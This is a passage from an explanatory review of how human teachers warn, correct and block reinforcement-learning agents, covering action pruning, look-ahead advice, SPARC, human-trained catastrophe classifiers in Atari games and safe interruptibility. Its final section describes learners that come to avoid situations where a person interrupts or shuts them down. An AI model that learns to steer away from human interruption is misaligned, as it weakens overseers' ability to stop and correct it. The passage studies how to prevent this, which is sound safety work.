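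In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues repeated the test with 26 volunteers, who labelled the moves in recorded games of Pac-Man. The learner treated each label as 70% likely to be correct. Its average score over 1,000 games was 462 on one board and 413 on another, compared with 426 and 354 without a teacher. With labels from a simulated teacher, it averaged 444 and 372. The simulated teacher was based on only one way to win and marked other good moves as wrong, whereas the volunteers accepted several strategies.

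The volunteers gave no label about 30 percent of the time, and a teacher's silence can be hard to interpret. Cederborg and colleagues told half of the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean that it had made no mistake. Labels given under this instruction were less useful, with scores of 447 and 371. Similarly, a robot whose teacher only gives warnings cannot tell whether silence means that a move is safe or that the teacher has not noticed the danger.

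### Removing the action from the list

Even a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic mistake may be too high. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe a way to rule an action out altogether, called action pruning. They place a program between the learner and the world. The program can change the actions the learner sends and the states and rewards it receives, so it works with any learning method.

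One example is a grid with a goal worth 1 and lava pits worth −200. When the learner tries to move into a pit, the program blocks the move and reports that the learner is still in the same square, with a reward of −200 or lower. It also stores the state and action so that it can block the same move later without the teacher.

At the stairwell, the robot sends the command "forward" and the teacher rejects it. The wheels do not turn, and the robot receives a penalty for the attempt. From then on, the program blocks "forward" at this spot without the teacher. The block does not depend on what the robot has learned, and it also applies when the robot picks a move at random.

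Reward shaping can use the same knowledge, but it does not block the action. If the program changed only the rewards, the command would still reach the wheels, and the robot would receive the extra −100 after falling down the stairs.

Pruning also makes a teacher's mistakes the hardest to correct, because a robot that can never try a move cannot discover that it is safe. Abel and colleagues show how a teacher with imperfect knowledge can avoid ruling out the best action. If the teacher can estimate the true long-term value of every action to within β points, the program blocks an action only when its estimated value is more than 2β below the highest estimate. The best action is never blocked, because in the worst case the teacher has rated it β too low and another action β too high. By similar reasoning, no remaining action can be more than 4β worse than the best. That limit applies to each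 choice, so several poor choices in a row can add up to a larger loss.

Suppose the teacher rates left at 8, right at 1, back at 0 and forward at −90. If β is 5, the program blocks everything below 8 − 10 = −2, which removes only forward. If β is 50, the cut-off is 8 − 100 = −92, so forward is still allowed. A teacher this uncertain cannot block forward without the risk of blocking the best move. Most people would block it anyway, because missing a good route is much less serious than losing the robot down the stairs.

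Abel and colleagues ran two small experiments in which a program took the place of the human teacher. In the first, learners played Catcher, a simple game similar to Pong, with a large penalty for moving the paddle too fast. A learner did much better early on if the program blocked excessive speeds. The unprotected learner had almost caught up after 400,000 actions, but its total score over that period was about five times worse. In the second experiment, the program let a simulated taxi drop off its passenger only at the destination. Two learning methods improved, one of them dramatically, because they no longer wasted time on drop-offs elsewhere. Pruning can therefore speed up learning as well as prevent harm.

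### Building the warning into the ratings

A designer might want a warning to influence the robot strongly at first without permanently ruling out a good action. Simply adding a penalty to the reward does not achieve this, because it changes what the robot is trying to maximise. If the penalty is mistaken, the robot may settle permanently on the wrong behaviour.

Potential-based shaping avoids this problem. The designer gives each state s a number φ(s), called its potential, and adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward whenever the robot moves from s to s′. These additions largely cancel out over a series of moves, so the best policy stays the same. But the potential describes states, whereas a warning concerns one action in a state.

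Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the idea to actions. In their look-ahead advice, the designer gives each combination of state and action a potential Φ(s, a), and adds the following to the reward:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

Here a′ is the action that the robot would choose in the next state. Over a series of moves, each potential enters once with a plus sign and once, a step later, with a minus sign. After discounting, the two cancel. All that remains is −Φ(s, a) for the first action, so the learned Q-value ends up lower than the true value by exactly that potential. The robot corrects for this by choosing the action with the highest value of

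Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a)

Once the Q-values are accurate, this sum equals the true long-term value of each action. The robot therefore ends up with the same best policy it would have learned without advice, even if the advice was bad.

To enter the warning at the stairwell, the designer sets Φ to −100 for forward and 0 for everything else. On the first visit, the sums are −100 for forward and 0 for the other moves, so the robot avoids the edge unless it moves at random. If it falls, it receives the real −100 and the formula adds 100, so the Q-value stays at 0 and the sum stays at −100, which is the true value. Without the warning, the robot would have reached this rating only after many falls.

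Now suppose the teacher was wrong and the "stairwell" is a ramp leading to a reward of 20. Each time the robot tries it, the shaped reward is 20 + 100 = 120. The Q-value rises to 60, then 90, then 105, and the sum goes from −100 to −40, then −10, then 5. After three tries, the robot prefers the ramp. If it goes forward only through random moves, once in 40 visits on average, three tries take about 120 visits.

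The guarantee therefore depends on the robot continuing to try the action that the teacher warned against. This is a reasonable way to correct the teacher's mistakes about a slow route or an awkward grip. But if the warning is about an open stairwell and is correct, a robot that tests it will fall, which is what the warning was meant to prevent. A designer can prevent random moves over the edge, but then no method can let the robot discover a mistaken warning unless it can get information about the action without carrying it out.

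The designer could get a similar effect without changing the reward by starting the value of "forward" at −100 instead of 0. Abel and colleagues note that, under some assumptions, potential-based shaping is equivalent to giving a Q-learner different starting values.

Look-ahead advice uses potentials that the designer sets in advance, but a teacher thinks of new warnings while the robot learns. A later method, dynamic potential-based advice, learns the potentials from advice as it arrives. Its inventors claimed that it left the best policy unchanged, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that later theoretical and experimental work disproved this. That work also produced an alternative, Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping, which does not alter the reward. Under certain conditions, a learner using it reaches the best policy even when the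 advice is misleading, and good advice can still speed up learning.

### Warnings in ordinary language

All of these methods require the teacher's warning to be matched to a specific action in a specific state, but spoken warnings are seldom that precise. In *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL*, Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2017) asked five people to explain how to play the video game Mario Bros. The participants talked about objects, such as enemies and coins, and never gave a distance or speed. Krening and colleagues therefore attached each instruction to a type of object and let the learner find out which positions the instruction applied to.

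Krening and colleagues first had to separate advice ("jump on enemies") from warnings ("do not fall into chasms"). They used sentiment analysis, software that classifies text as positive, neutral or negative, and counted positive and neutral sentences as advice and negative ones as warnings. At first this worked badly, because people often mention a danger when they explain what to do about it. The software classified "There are holes in the ground you should jump over" as negative, although it is advice. When people explained the game in their own words, only 47 percent of the sentences it classified as negative were warnings.

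Krening and colleagues then split each negative sentence into clauses and reclassified it as advice if at least half of the clauses were positive or neutral. In the example about holes, the first clause was negative but the second was neutral, so the sentence counted as advice. Overall accuracy rose from 56 to 83 percent for explanations in people's own words, and from 50 to 86 percent when the researchers asked for one action per object.

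The learner stored advice as a temporary rating of +2,000 for an action and a warning as −2,000, both far larger than any reward in the game. It then added up each action's ratings across all the objects in view. If an enemy and a coin were both to the right, for example, a warning against walking into enemies cancelled the advice to walk towards coins. Jumping to the right, which the teacher had recommended for enemies, then had the highest total. After a set number of encounters, the learner dropped the temporary ratings and relied on its own experience.

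At the stairwell, the warning "don't drive forward at open stairs" gives forward a rating of −2,000, so the robot turns away. But if the teacher has also told it to drive forward whenever it sees the reception desk, and the desk is visible beyond the stairs, the two ratings add up to 0. The other three moves are also rated 0, so the robot has a 1 in 4 chance of driving forward and falling. When the warning expires, the rating for forward returns to 0, because a robot that has always obeyed the warning has learned nothing about the stairs.

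A misread warning is more dangerous than a missing one, because the robot takes it as advice and does what the teacher warned against. In one of Krening and colleagues' examples, the learner follows advice the first 25 times it meets an object in a given position. A robot that misread the warning about the stairs could drive over the edge up to 25 times before it started relying on its own experience. Krening and colleagues argue that a misclassification "is not disastrous", since the learner finds out early what to avoid. Their argument holds for a game that restarts after every fall, but it doesn't hold for a robot that a fall could break.

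In the learning tests, adding warnings to advice roughly doubled the learner's reward. After 400 rounds with the best advice about chasms, Mario fell into 16 percent of those he met, compared with 34 percent without advice. The tests used answers from a form on which people chose an action for each object, so they do not show how well the whole process works from speech to action. The form, which showed a picture of each object, also helped people remember the dangers. Chasms killed Mario more often than anything else, yet none of the five participants gave usable advice about them when explaining the game freely, while all five did on the form.

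### How the methods compare

The table assumes that the teacher sends one warning before the robot first drives forward at the stairwell.

| Method | Does it prevent this action? | Does it teach the robot for next time? | What happens if the warning is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided choice | Yes, if the warning arrives during the pause | Not about the avoided action | The robot misses one good move |
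| Feedback on an announced intention | Yes, if it arrives in time and outweighs earlier praise | Yes, as a stored example | The robot may avoid the action until the teacher approves of it |
| Action biasing | Usually, if the weight is large | Only until the weight fades | The robot's own reward takes over as the weight fades |
| Advise, extended to intentions | It makes the action less likely | Yes, as a stored label | A "right" label or enough good experience outweighs it |
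| Action pruning | Yes, including random moves | The block remains, but the robot needs a penalty to learn from it | The robot may never be able to use a good action |
| Look-ahead advice | Yes, except for random moves | Yes, through the potential | The robot recovers if it keeps trying the action |
| Spoken warning sorted by sentiment | Usually, unless the software misreads it or other advice cancels it | Only for a set number of encounters | The robot avoids a good action until the warning expires |

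## Do people teach robots in advance, and do fewer failures follow?

A robot can use a warning only if somebody gives one, and people do often try to influence what a robot will do next, even when they can only reward or punish what it has just done. In several experiments since 2006, robots that people taught in advance learned faster or failed less often. But most of these experiments tested pointing or commands rather than warnings, and the largest differences came from a comparison that changed several things at once.

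### Teaching a robot to bake a cake

Thomaz and Breazeal asked people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. The kitchen has a shelf, a table, an oven and five objects: flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. Sophie has to put the bowl on the table, add the flour and eggs, mix them with the spoon, pour the batter into the tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen has more than 10,000 possible states, and many actions, such as putting the spoon in the oven, end the attempt in failure and restart the simulation.

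In the first study, teachers could send only rewards, which they could attach to particular objects. Thomaz and Breazeal told them to use rewards as feedback on what Sophie had done, but 15 of the 18 teachers rewarded objects that Sophie had not yet used. These teachers were probably suggesting what to use next.

A robot that credits every signal to its last move would misinterpret these rewards, just as it would misinterpret a warning.

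Thomaz and Breazeal then gave teachers a separate way to point at objects. In the second study, they compared 11 novices who could use this guidance with 17 who could not. With guidance, Sophie failed 38 percent less often, an average of 11.8 times instead of 18.9, and training took 55 percent fewer actions.

With guidance, Sophie failed fewer times in total because training was shorter. The number of actions fell more than the number of failures, so failures per action rose by almost 40 percent. If training without guidance took 1,000 actions, with 1.9 failures per 100, training with guidance would take 450 actions, with 2.6 failures per 100. The owner of a real robot would still benefit, because the repair bill depends on the total number of accidents. But the guidance pointed Sophie towards useful objects and did not forbid anything, so a robot taught this way could still make its first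 serious mistake.

### The same guidance on a physical robot

*Effect of human guidance and state space size on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Suay and Chernova, 2011) was the first study to try this method on a physical robot. Nao, a small humanoid robot, sat at a table and learned to sort magnetic objects into two cups. It had eleven actions, such as taking a picture, picking up an object with either hand and dropping it. The teacher watched through a webcam and could click on part of the table or one of the robot's shoulders to limit Nao's choice to actions involving that area or arm. A click always left at least two actions, so the teacher could not dictate which one Nao took.

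The four experiments combined two conditions. The teacher either could or could not give guidance, and Nao distinguished either 360 or 6,480 states. In the smaller version, a single measurement told Nao whether an object was plain or patterned. In the larger one, Nao had four measurements and had to learn which combinations belonged together. Training ended when Nao could put three objects into each cup without help. Suay (2016), a thesis that includes this work, gives these averages over three trials:

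| Possible states | Guidance | States visited | Actions | Minutes | Sum of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | No | 22.0 | 134.7 | 18 | −44.7 |
| 360 | Yes | 11.3 | 82.0 | 14 | +16.7 |
| 6,480 | No | 68.7 | 366.7 | 55 | −74.7 |
| 6,480 | Yes | 42.7 | 201.0 | 31 | +58.0 |

Guidance saved 22 percent of the training time in the small version and 44 percent in the large one. Suay and Chernova conclude that guidance helps more as the number of states grows, but the evidence is mixed. The saving in actions rose only from 39 to 45 percent, and the reduction in states visited fell from about 48 to 38 percent. With three trials per condition, differences of this size could be due to chance.

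The study did not count failures, and a wrong move at the table did no harm. The sum of rewards is the closest substitute for a failure count. The teacher followed a fixed plan, rewarding or punishing each of the first 20 actions, then only mistakes and the five actions after each mistake. The sum was negative without guidance and positive with it, which suggests that Nao made fewer wrong choices when guided. The only teacher, Suay, had practised many times, so the results show what guidance can do when the teacher is an expert.

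Beginners did much worse in another study Suay reports, in which 31 people taught Nao to catch small crawling toys by sweeping them closer, picking them up or waiting. Each person had ten minutes with each of three teaching methods. With rewards and guidance, even the most successful participant taught Nao the right action in only about 22 percent of the 100 possible positions. This was partly because the robot was slow. A sweep took about five seconds and a pick-up about nine, so even a session of only sweeps would have allowed just 120 actions.

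The participants taught sweeping and picking up more accurately with a method that let them choose the Nao robot's next action from a list or correct its last one. However, some sent corrections too late, and the program stored these with the wrong situation.

People were also poor judges of what Nao had learned from rewards and guidance. Their ratings of its success were almost unrelated to its accuracy, with a correlation of 0.16 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match). A teacher who cannot tell what a robot has learned may stop supervising it too early.

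### Showing the intended action first

A teacher can object to a specific move if the robot shows what it is about to do. Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2017), in *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, rebuilt Sophie's kitchen to test a method based on this idea. They call it SPARC, short for Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies. It works as follows:

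1. The robot selects its highest-rated action and looks at the object or place involved.
2. It waits two seconds.
3. If the teacher clicks on another object or place, the robot carries out the corresponding action instead, and the program gives that action a reward of 0.5.
4. If the teacher does nothing, the robot carries out its own choice, and the program gives that action a reward of 0.25.

A correction therefore both rejects the robot's proposed action and tells it what to do instead. Like Thomaz and Breazeal's guidance, it doesn't lower the rating of the rejected action. If the teacher redirects the delivery robot from the stairwell to the lift, and a trolley later blocks the way to the lift, the robot may again propose going forward to the stairwell.

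The 40 participants knew little about machine learning. Each taught Sophie three times with SPARC and three times with a rebuilt version of Thomaz and Breazeal's method, which combined feedback, guidance and an undo function. Half started with SPARC and half with the older method. Each session lasted up to 25 minutes, and Sophie then made one attempt without help. One researcher also taught Sophie five times with each method, always using the best possible strategy.

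| Measure | Feedback and guidance | SPARC |
|---|---|---|
| Median teaching time in the first session, for people who started with the method | 16.3 minutes | 9.0 minutes |
| Median teaching time in their third session | 6.2 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Average workload, for people who started with the method | 12.9 | 9.0 |
| Average workload, for people who used it second | 13.9 | 7.4 |
| Expert's average teaching time | 4.5 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
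| Expert's average number of failures | 3.2 | 0 |

The workload score averages six ratings that participants gave after using each method, including mental demand, effort and frustration. Participants also caused fewer failures with SPARC in every session. In their last session with it, at least half of each group had no failures. When Senft and colleagues asked which robot they preferred, 38 of the 40 chose the one with SPARC, and half of all participants mentioned being in control. Ten found the older method more natural, and one reason they gave was that "people learn from their mistakes faster".

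SPARC did better on every measure, but it differed from the older method in more than the timing of the teacher's signals. SPARC let teachers choose any action, whereas the older method only let them point to objects that the robot, Sophie, was facing, so they could not send it to another part of the kitchen.

SPARC also entered rewards automatically, while the older method relied on people to reward each correct action, which many did not do consistently. Only 12.5 percent of participants taught the whole task with the older method. In Thomaz and Breazeal's own work, only one participant in 13 failed, although those participants knew more about machine learning.

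The rebuilt version may also have put the older method at a disadvantage. Senft and colleagues did not have the original program, so they worked from the published description and changed how Sophie chose actions. They also used a learning rule that does not pass value back from later steps to earlier ones, so a successful cake at the end could not make up for a step the teacher forgot to reward. This affected the older method more, because SPARC never omits a reward.

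The expert's results avoid many of these problems, since the expert used the best strategy with both methods and always succeeded. The older method still led to an average of 3.2 failures, because the expert could not stop Sophie from carrying out a bad action. Guidance before an action therefore prevents harm only if it covers the harmful action.

Even the expert's results do not show whether SPARC's advantage came from seeing the intended action, being able to block it or being able to choose another. Senft and colleagues did not include a group of teachers who could see and reject an action but not replace it, which would have helped to answer this. Their expert also knew the right move at every step and worked in a simulated kitchen where each action always had the same result.

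SPARC depends heavily on the teacher's attention, because the program treats silence as approval. If the teacher at the stairwell looks away for two seconds, the robot drives over the edge, and the program records a reward of 0.25 for the move. With a learning rate of 0.5, the rating of forward rises from 0 to 0.125, and the robot will propose the same move next time. If the teacher is watching then and clicks on the lift, the rating of left rises to at least 0.25, above that of forward. One correction would therefore reverse the mistake in the ratings, but it would not repair any damage from the fall.

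Teachers can also use the pause to check what the robot has learned before they leave it alone. In the kitchen, 37.5 percent of participants let Sophie complete the whole task without any commands before they started the test. They could still have stepped in if Sophie had proposed something wrong.

### Recommending a move or judging one

*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) compared judging a program's last action with recommending its next one. Twenty students with no experience of machine learning helped a program learn Mountain Car, the task of rocking a weak car out of a valley. Ten could say yes or no to the car's last action, which raised or lowered its reward by 1. The other ten could tell it to accelerate left or right on the next step, and it did so. Bignold and colleagues explained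 the best solution to everyone first, and gave them half a second per step to respond. A recommendation may still be useful if it comes late, when a judgement would often apply to the wrong action.

Students who recommended actions did so on more than twice as many steps as students who judged actions, and they were about twice as accurate. Accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, so the judgements were right at most about half the time, which is roughly what random yes-or-no answers would achieve.

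Bignold and colleagues suspect that delay caused much of this difference. The car usually needs to keep accelerating in one direction for many steps, so "right" is probably still correct one step late. But an untrained car changes its action almost at random, so a "no" that arrives one step late may reject a good action. The errors fit this explanation, because wrong recommendations were concentrated in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes.

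This is a problem for warnings as well as for punishment, because a warning also applies to one particular action, even though it comes beforehand. Suppose the delivery robot plans to go forward, and the teacher calls out "no" just as it switches to going left. The warning then counts against going left, whereas a late "go left" would still be right. So the study favours early recommendations more clearly than early warnings. A robot can reduce the problem by keeping to its announced action until the teacher has had time to respond, as SPARC does for two seconds.

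The groups were small, and Bignold and colleagues used an unusually loose threshold for statistical significance. Researchers commonly require a p-value below 0.05, which means that a difference at least this large would arise less than 5 percent of the time if the two methods were equal. Bignold and colleagues accepted values up to 0.1146, exactly the value of the weakest result they counted as significant. The differences in accuracy and in the number of steps with advice also meet the usual threshold, but the difference in the share of steps with advice (p ≈ 0.11) does not. The study did not measure failures, so it shows that people gave better advice before an action, but not that the learner was safer.

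### What people mean by a reward

In the same study, 66 percent of the judgements were positive on average, so a robot that learns only from punishment would miss most of such teachers' feedback. It might also misunderstand the rest, because people do not seem to treat rewards and punishments as amounts for a learner to add up.

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues compare two explanations of how people teach with rewards. Teachers may use rewards as incentives and expect the learner to seek as many as possible. Or they may use them to signal that an action was right, and expect the learner to work out what the teacher wants. The two often lead to the same behaviour, but they differ when a learner can earn rewards by repeating part of a task.

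Suppose the teacher wants the delivery robot to go along the corridor to the lift, and enters +1 for every step towards it and −0.5 for every step back. With a discount factor of 0.9, one step forward and one step back earn

1 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0.55

Ho and colleagues call this a positive reward cycle. Repeating it for ever earns a total of 0.55 / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 2.89. When the robot is one step from the lift, going in earns 1 and ends the trial, while stepping back and repeating the cycle for ever is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 2.89 ≈ 2.1. A robot that maximises reward therefore never reaches the lift. To bring the cycle's total below zero, the teacher would have to punish each step back by more than 1.11 points or give smaller rewards for steps forward.

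A learner that treats each signal as an evaluation of the action avoids this problem. It learns that steps towards the lift are right and steps back are wrong, so it goes to the lift.

Ho and colleagues tested which kind of learner people have in mind by asking them to train virtual dogs to follow a path. People gave feedback on individual actions in the first set of experiments, taught a dog programmed to improve over time in the second, and taught learning programs in the third. Some of these programs maximised rewards, while others treated them as signs. People showed a strong bias towards using feedback as communication, whereas teachers who saw their rewards as incentives should have avoided or removed positive reward cycles. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* reported the same conclusion from two earlier experiments.

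Punishments seem to work similarly. In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expected a harmless punishment that carried a message to be as effective as a harmful one.

A teacher who enters −1 may be saying only that an action is wrong, not how harmful it is. With a single "bad" button, the teacher sends the same signal whether the robot is heading for the stairs or taking a wrong turn. A robot that treats this signal as an ordinary penalty may accept it in exchange for a faster delivery. Methods such as Advise, which treat labels as evidence about which action is right, fit people's intentions better. If the harm could be permanent, the designer still has to specify how serious it is or block the action.

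### Punishing a child's reach

Psychologists studied the timing of punishment long before people taught robots. *Punishment* (Solomon, 1964), a review of mostly animal research, reports that punishment suppresses an action less the longer it is delayed. The order of events also matters. A cat shocked while eating may stop eating to the point of starvation, but if the shock comes first, as a signal that food is available, the cat may start eating within five seconds.

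In other experiments in the 1960s, an adult punished some children as they reached for an attractive toy and others after they had picked it up. When the adult left them alone with such a toy, the children punished while reaching were generally better at resisting it. Punishment at that moment comes after the reach but before the child picks up the toy, so it is also a warning about picking it up.

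A penalty changes a Q-value by the same amount whether it comes before or after the action, so these results do not show that a robot would learn more from an early signal.

Toner points out in *Punitive and non-punitive discipline and subsequent rule-following in young children* that a child learns from punishment what not to do, but not necessarily what to do instead. Punishment may also work only while the child expects it. Rats shocked for pressing a food lever pressed it less during those sessions, but in sessions without shocks they often pressed it more than before the punishment began.

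Solomon describes an experiment in which animals learned one route to food and were then punished for taking it. Once the experimenters provided a new route to food, the animals did not return to the old one. Even mild punishment can have a lasting effect when there is a rewarded alternative. SPARC always provides one, because the teacher can reject a move only by choosing another.

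## What happens when a person blocks harmful actions throughout training?

Senft and colleagues let teachers stop any action that Sophie proposed, but they did not test punishing the same actions afterwards instead. Saunders and colleagues made a comparison of this kind in the same year, 2017. They trained programs to play three Atari video games and counted how often each program caused a harm they had ruled out in advance. In each game, a person, and later an automatic safeguard, tried to block one program's harmful moves before they reached the game. Another program could make such moves but was penalized for them.

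### Three games with forbidden moves

Losing an Atari game does no real harm, so the researchers had to choose which outcomes would count as catastrophes. In Pong, the program must not move its paddle into a zone near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it controls a bird chased by a coyote and must not lose a life on the first level.

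A person can prevent each of these at the last moment without being good at the game. In Pong, for example, the person only has to move the paddle up just before it enters the zone. Saunders and colleagues left out harms that take more foresight to prevent, such as losing a point in Pong, where the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames (single pictures of the game) earlier.

Training had three stages:

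1. For about 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the program chose a forbidden move, the person replaced it with a safe one and penalised the attempt. The computer stored each situation, the move the program had chosen and whether the person had blocked it.
2. The researchers paused the game and used these records to train a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories. It learned to imitate the person's decisions.
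3. The classifier took over from the person, and the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours while the program went on learning. The researchers never switched the classifier off.

Failing to block a catastrophic action was worse than blocking a safe one by mistake. Saunders and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a classifier that blocks any action with even a slight chance of being catastrophic, and relaxing it only until the program can learn the game.

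In Pong, the safe replacement was always "up". In Space Invaders, the classifier removed the shot and kept the rest of the move. In Road Runner, the program received its penalty and had to choose again.

In Pong, the comparison program also began under the person's protection. After the person left, it still received the penalty for entering the zone, but nothing blocked it from entering. The comparison therefore shows what blocking adds for a learner that already has some experience of the penalty.

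In Pong and Space Invaders, the programs with a classifier caused no catastrophes and still played well. In Road Runner, the classifier failed to stop some deaths, but the bird died only about once in 10,000 frames, compared with once in 200 for a program with no oversight. The punished programs never stopped causing catastrophes. They also seemed to improve more slowly than the blocked programs and ended with much lower scores.

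A classifier that recognises every forbidden move will necessarily reduce the count of catastrophes to zero. It was less obvious that a few hours of one person's decisions would be enough to train such a classifier, or that the program could still learn the game while being constantly blocked. The Pong classifier also stopped every catastrophe by several other learners it had not been trained on, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

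All three dangers were visible on the screen and avoidable at the last moment, and the overseers had defined them themselves. A delivery robot's teacher would have a harder job, because a heavy robot may need several metres to stop and the teacher would have to recognise the danger well before the robot reached the edge.

### Why the punished program kept relapsing

The delivery robot stores its ratings in a table. After one fall, the entry for "forward" at the stairwell stays at −50 until the robot tries that move again. The Atari programs instead used neural networks, which calculate every choice from one shared set of numbers. Changing those numbers to improve play in one situation can alter the program's choices in another.

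A program can forget what it has learned about a danger as it continues training. Once it avoids the forbidden zone, it stops receiving penalties there, but it keeps adjusting its numbers to win points elsewhere. Over time, these adjustments can erase what it learned about the zone, and it has to enter the zone again to relearn it. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. "Catastrophic" describes the loss of learning, which can also happen in tasks that involve no danger.

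Another possible explanation was that the Pong program entered the zone by chance, because it chose its moves by probability. Saunders and colleagues tested this by switching off the blocked program's learning, its random choices, or both, and counting how often it attempted a forbidden move. The table gives the average number of attempts per game.

| How the program chose its moves | Still learning | Learning switched off |
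|---|---|---|
| By probability | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the move it rated highest | 0.079 | 0 |

With learning on and moves chosen by probability, the program attempted a catastrophe about once in 83 games. Removing chance while the program was still learning raised the rate more than sixfold, to about once in 13 games. Switching off learning alone cut the original rate to a quarter, and removing chance as well brought it to zero. Saunders and colleagues conclude that forgetting was the main cause. They also found that the program's probability of making a catastrophic move still varied between one in a billion and 0.3 after it had mastered Pong.

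Those swings are a reason for caution about the zero. Switching off learning freezes the program at one moment, and a version frozen at a worse moment might have kept entering the zone. A designer who plans to stop a robot's learning before removing the safeguard would need to test the version the robot will use.

A robot that keeps learning can forget even a very large penalty, so it needs a block that stays in place.

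### How much of a person's time it takes

In a small grid world, a computer can keep a list of forbidden moves. Abel and colleagues point out that the person can leave once the learner has tried each of them. A video game has far too many screens for such a list, so a classifier has to generalise from examples, and the person must stay until there are enough to train it.

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time this takes as

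C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person needs to judge one observation. N is the number of attempted catastrophes that the classifier needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations the person has to judge for each attempt. In Pong, the values were 0.8 seconds, 166 observations and 120 attempts:

0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

The person therefore judged almost 20,000 frames to collect 120 useful examples. This was possible only because the untrained program kept trying to enter the zone. After 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid it, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with a program that was already this careful, the calculation would have been

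0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 seconds, or about 110 days

That is 110 days without a break, or more than 300 eight-hour shifts, to teach a classifier one very simple rule. Saunders and colleagues assume that people need at least 0.1 seconds per observation, and even at that speed the job would take two weeks.

The better a robot already behaves, the longer a person must watch it to collect enough mistakes to train a classifier. If a designer first trains the delivery robot in a simulator, for example, it will be safer because it will try to drive down the stairs less often, but collecting enough of those attempts will take much longer.

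Blocking can reduce the number of examples. In Space Invaders, the program starts on the left of the screen. After the person blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and for many games never went under the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimate that the person would have needed about 70 hours to collect examples from all three. They avoided this by starting some games with the program in the centre or on the right. A teacher could do the same with the delivery robot by placing it near several stairwells instead of waiting for it to find them.

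Examples of dangers that appear late in a task are harder to collect. In another Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, a character can die by walking off a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimated that the learning programs of the time might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and that watching them would take at least a year. At 0.8 seconds per frame, the rate for Pong, it would take about two and a half years.

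Several changes could reduce the time a person spends supervising. A better classifier would need fewer examples, especially if the person also explained what made an action catastrophic. The learner could seek out dangers early, while the person is there to block harmful actions. The person could also rest while the learner is in familiar, safe situations and return when it approaches something new.

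### Which action should the robot learn from?

When a teacher replaces a robot's action, the designer has to decide which action receives the reward or penalty, the one the robot chose or the one it carried out.

Suppose the delivery robot intends to drive forward at the stairwell, and the teacher sends it left into the lift instead. Reaching the lift earns a reward of 10 and ends the trial. All ratings start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5. The table shows the ratings after this step under five possible rules.

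| What the program records | Rating of forward | Rating of left | What the robot prefers if the teacher then leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward of 10, for the intended action | 5 | 0 | Forward, over the edge |
| A penalty of −100, for the intended action | −50 | 0 | Any move except forward |
| The reward of 10, for the executed action | 0 | 5 | Left |
| A penalty of −100, for the executed action | 0 | −50 | Any move except left, so it goes forward 1 time in 3 |
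| The penalty for the intended action and the reward for the executed one | −50 | 5 | Left |

If the program attributes the result of the teacher's correction to the action the robot intended, the teacher's help makes the robot more dangerous. The robot learns that choosing "forward" leads to the lift, which is true only while the teacher is there to correct it. Applying the penalty to the action it actually carried out is also a mistake, because the robot then learns to avoid the move that kept it safe.

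If the program credits the executed action, the robot learns about the lift but, as with SPARC's corrections, nothing about the stairs. Recording both facts avoids this, but the program must then make two updates from a single step.

Experiments with automatic safeguards also support penalising the intended action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) tested several safeguards on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a small flying robot. Replacing unsafe actions worked best on average across five learning algorithms, and adding a penalty whenever the safeguard was triggered improved training further. Attributing the outcome to the intended action, with the penalty added, gave better results than attributing it to the safe action that replaced it.

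### What the robot learns about the step before

A teacher's intervention can also change how the robot rates the move that led up to it. Suppose the robot is one step short of the stairwell. It can drive on and then turn left into the lift, which is worth 10, or it can take another corridor, which is worth 6. With a discount factor of 0.9, driving on is the better choice, but the teacher is nervous and turns the robot back at the edge half of the time, which earns it nothing.

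Q-learning rates the step towards the edge by the best move available there, whether or not the teacher lets the robot make it. The rating is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the robot drives on. Sarsa rates the step by the move that actually follows, which is the lift half of the time and the turn back the other half. The rating averages 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the robot takes the other corridor.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes the same problem in a warehouse. A robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. The average reward for working outside drops to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although the owner would rather have the boxes brought in.

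Orseau and Armstrong wanted a learner to end up behaving as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) puts the aim this way: the learner should discover how its environment works without learning the pattern of interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning achieves this in the long run, under certain conditions, and that Sarsa does not. A small change repairs Sarsa. The ordinary rule moves the rating of the last action towards

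r + γ Q(s′, the next action carried out)

and the repaired rule, which they call Safe Sarsa, moves it towards

r + γ Q(s′, an action drawn from the robot's own policy)

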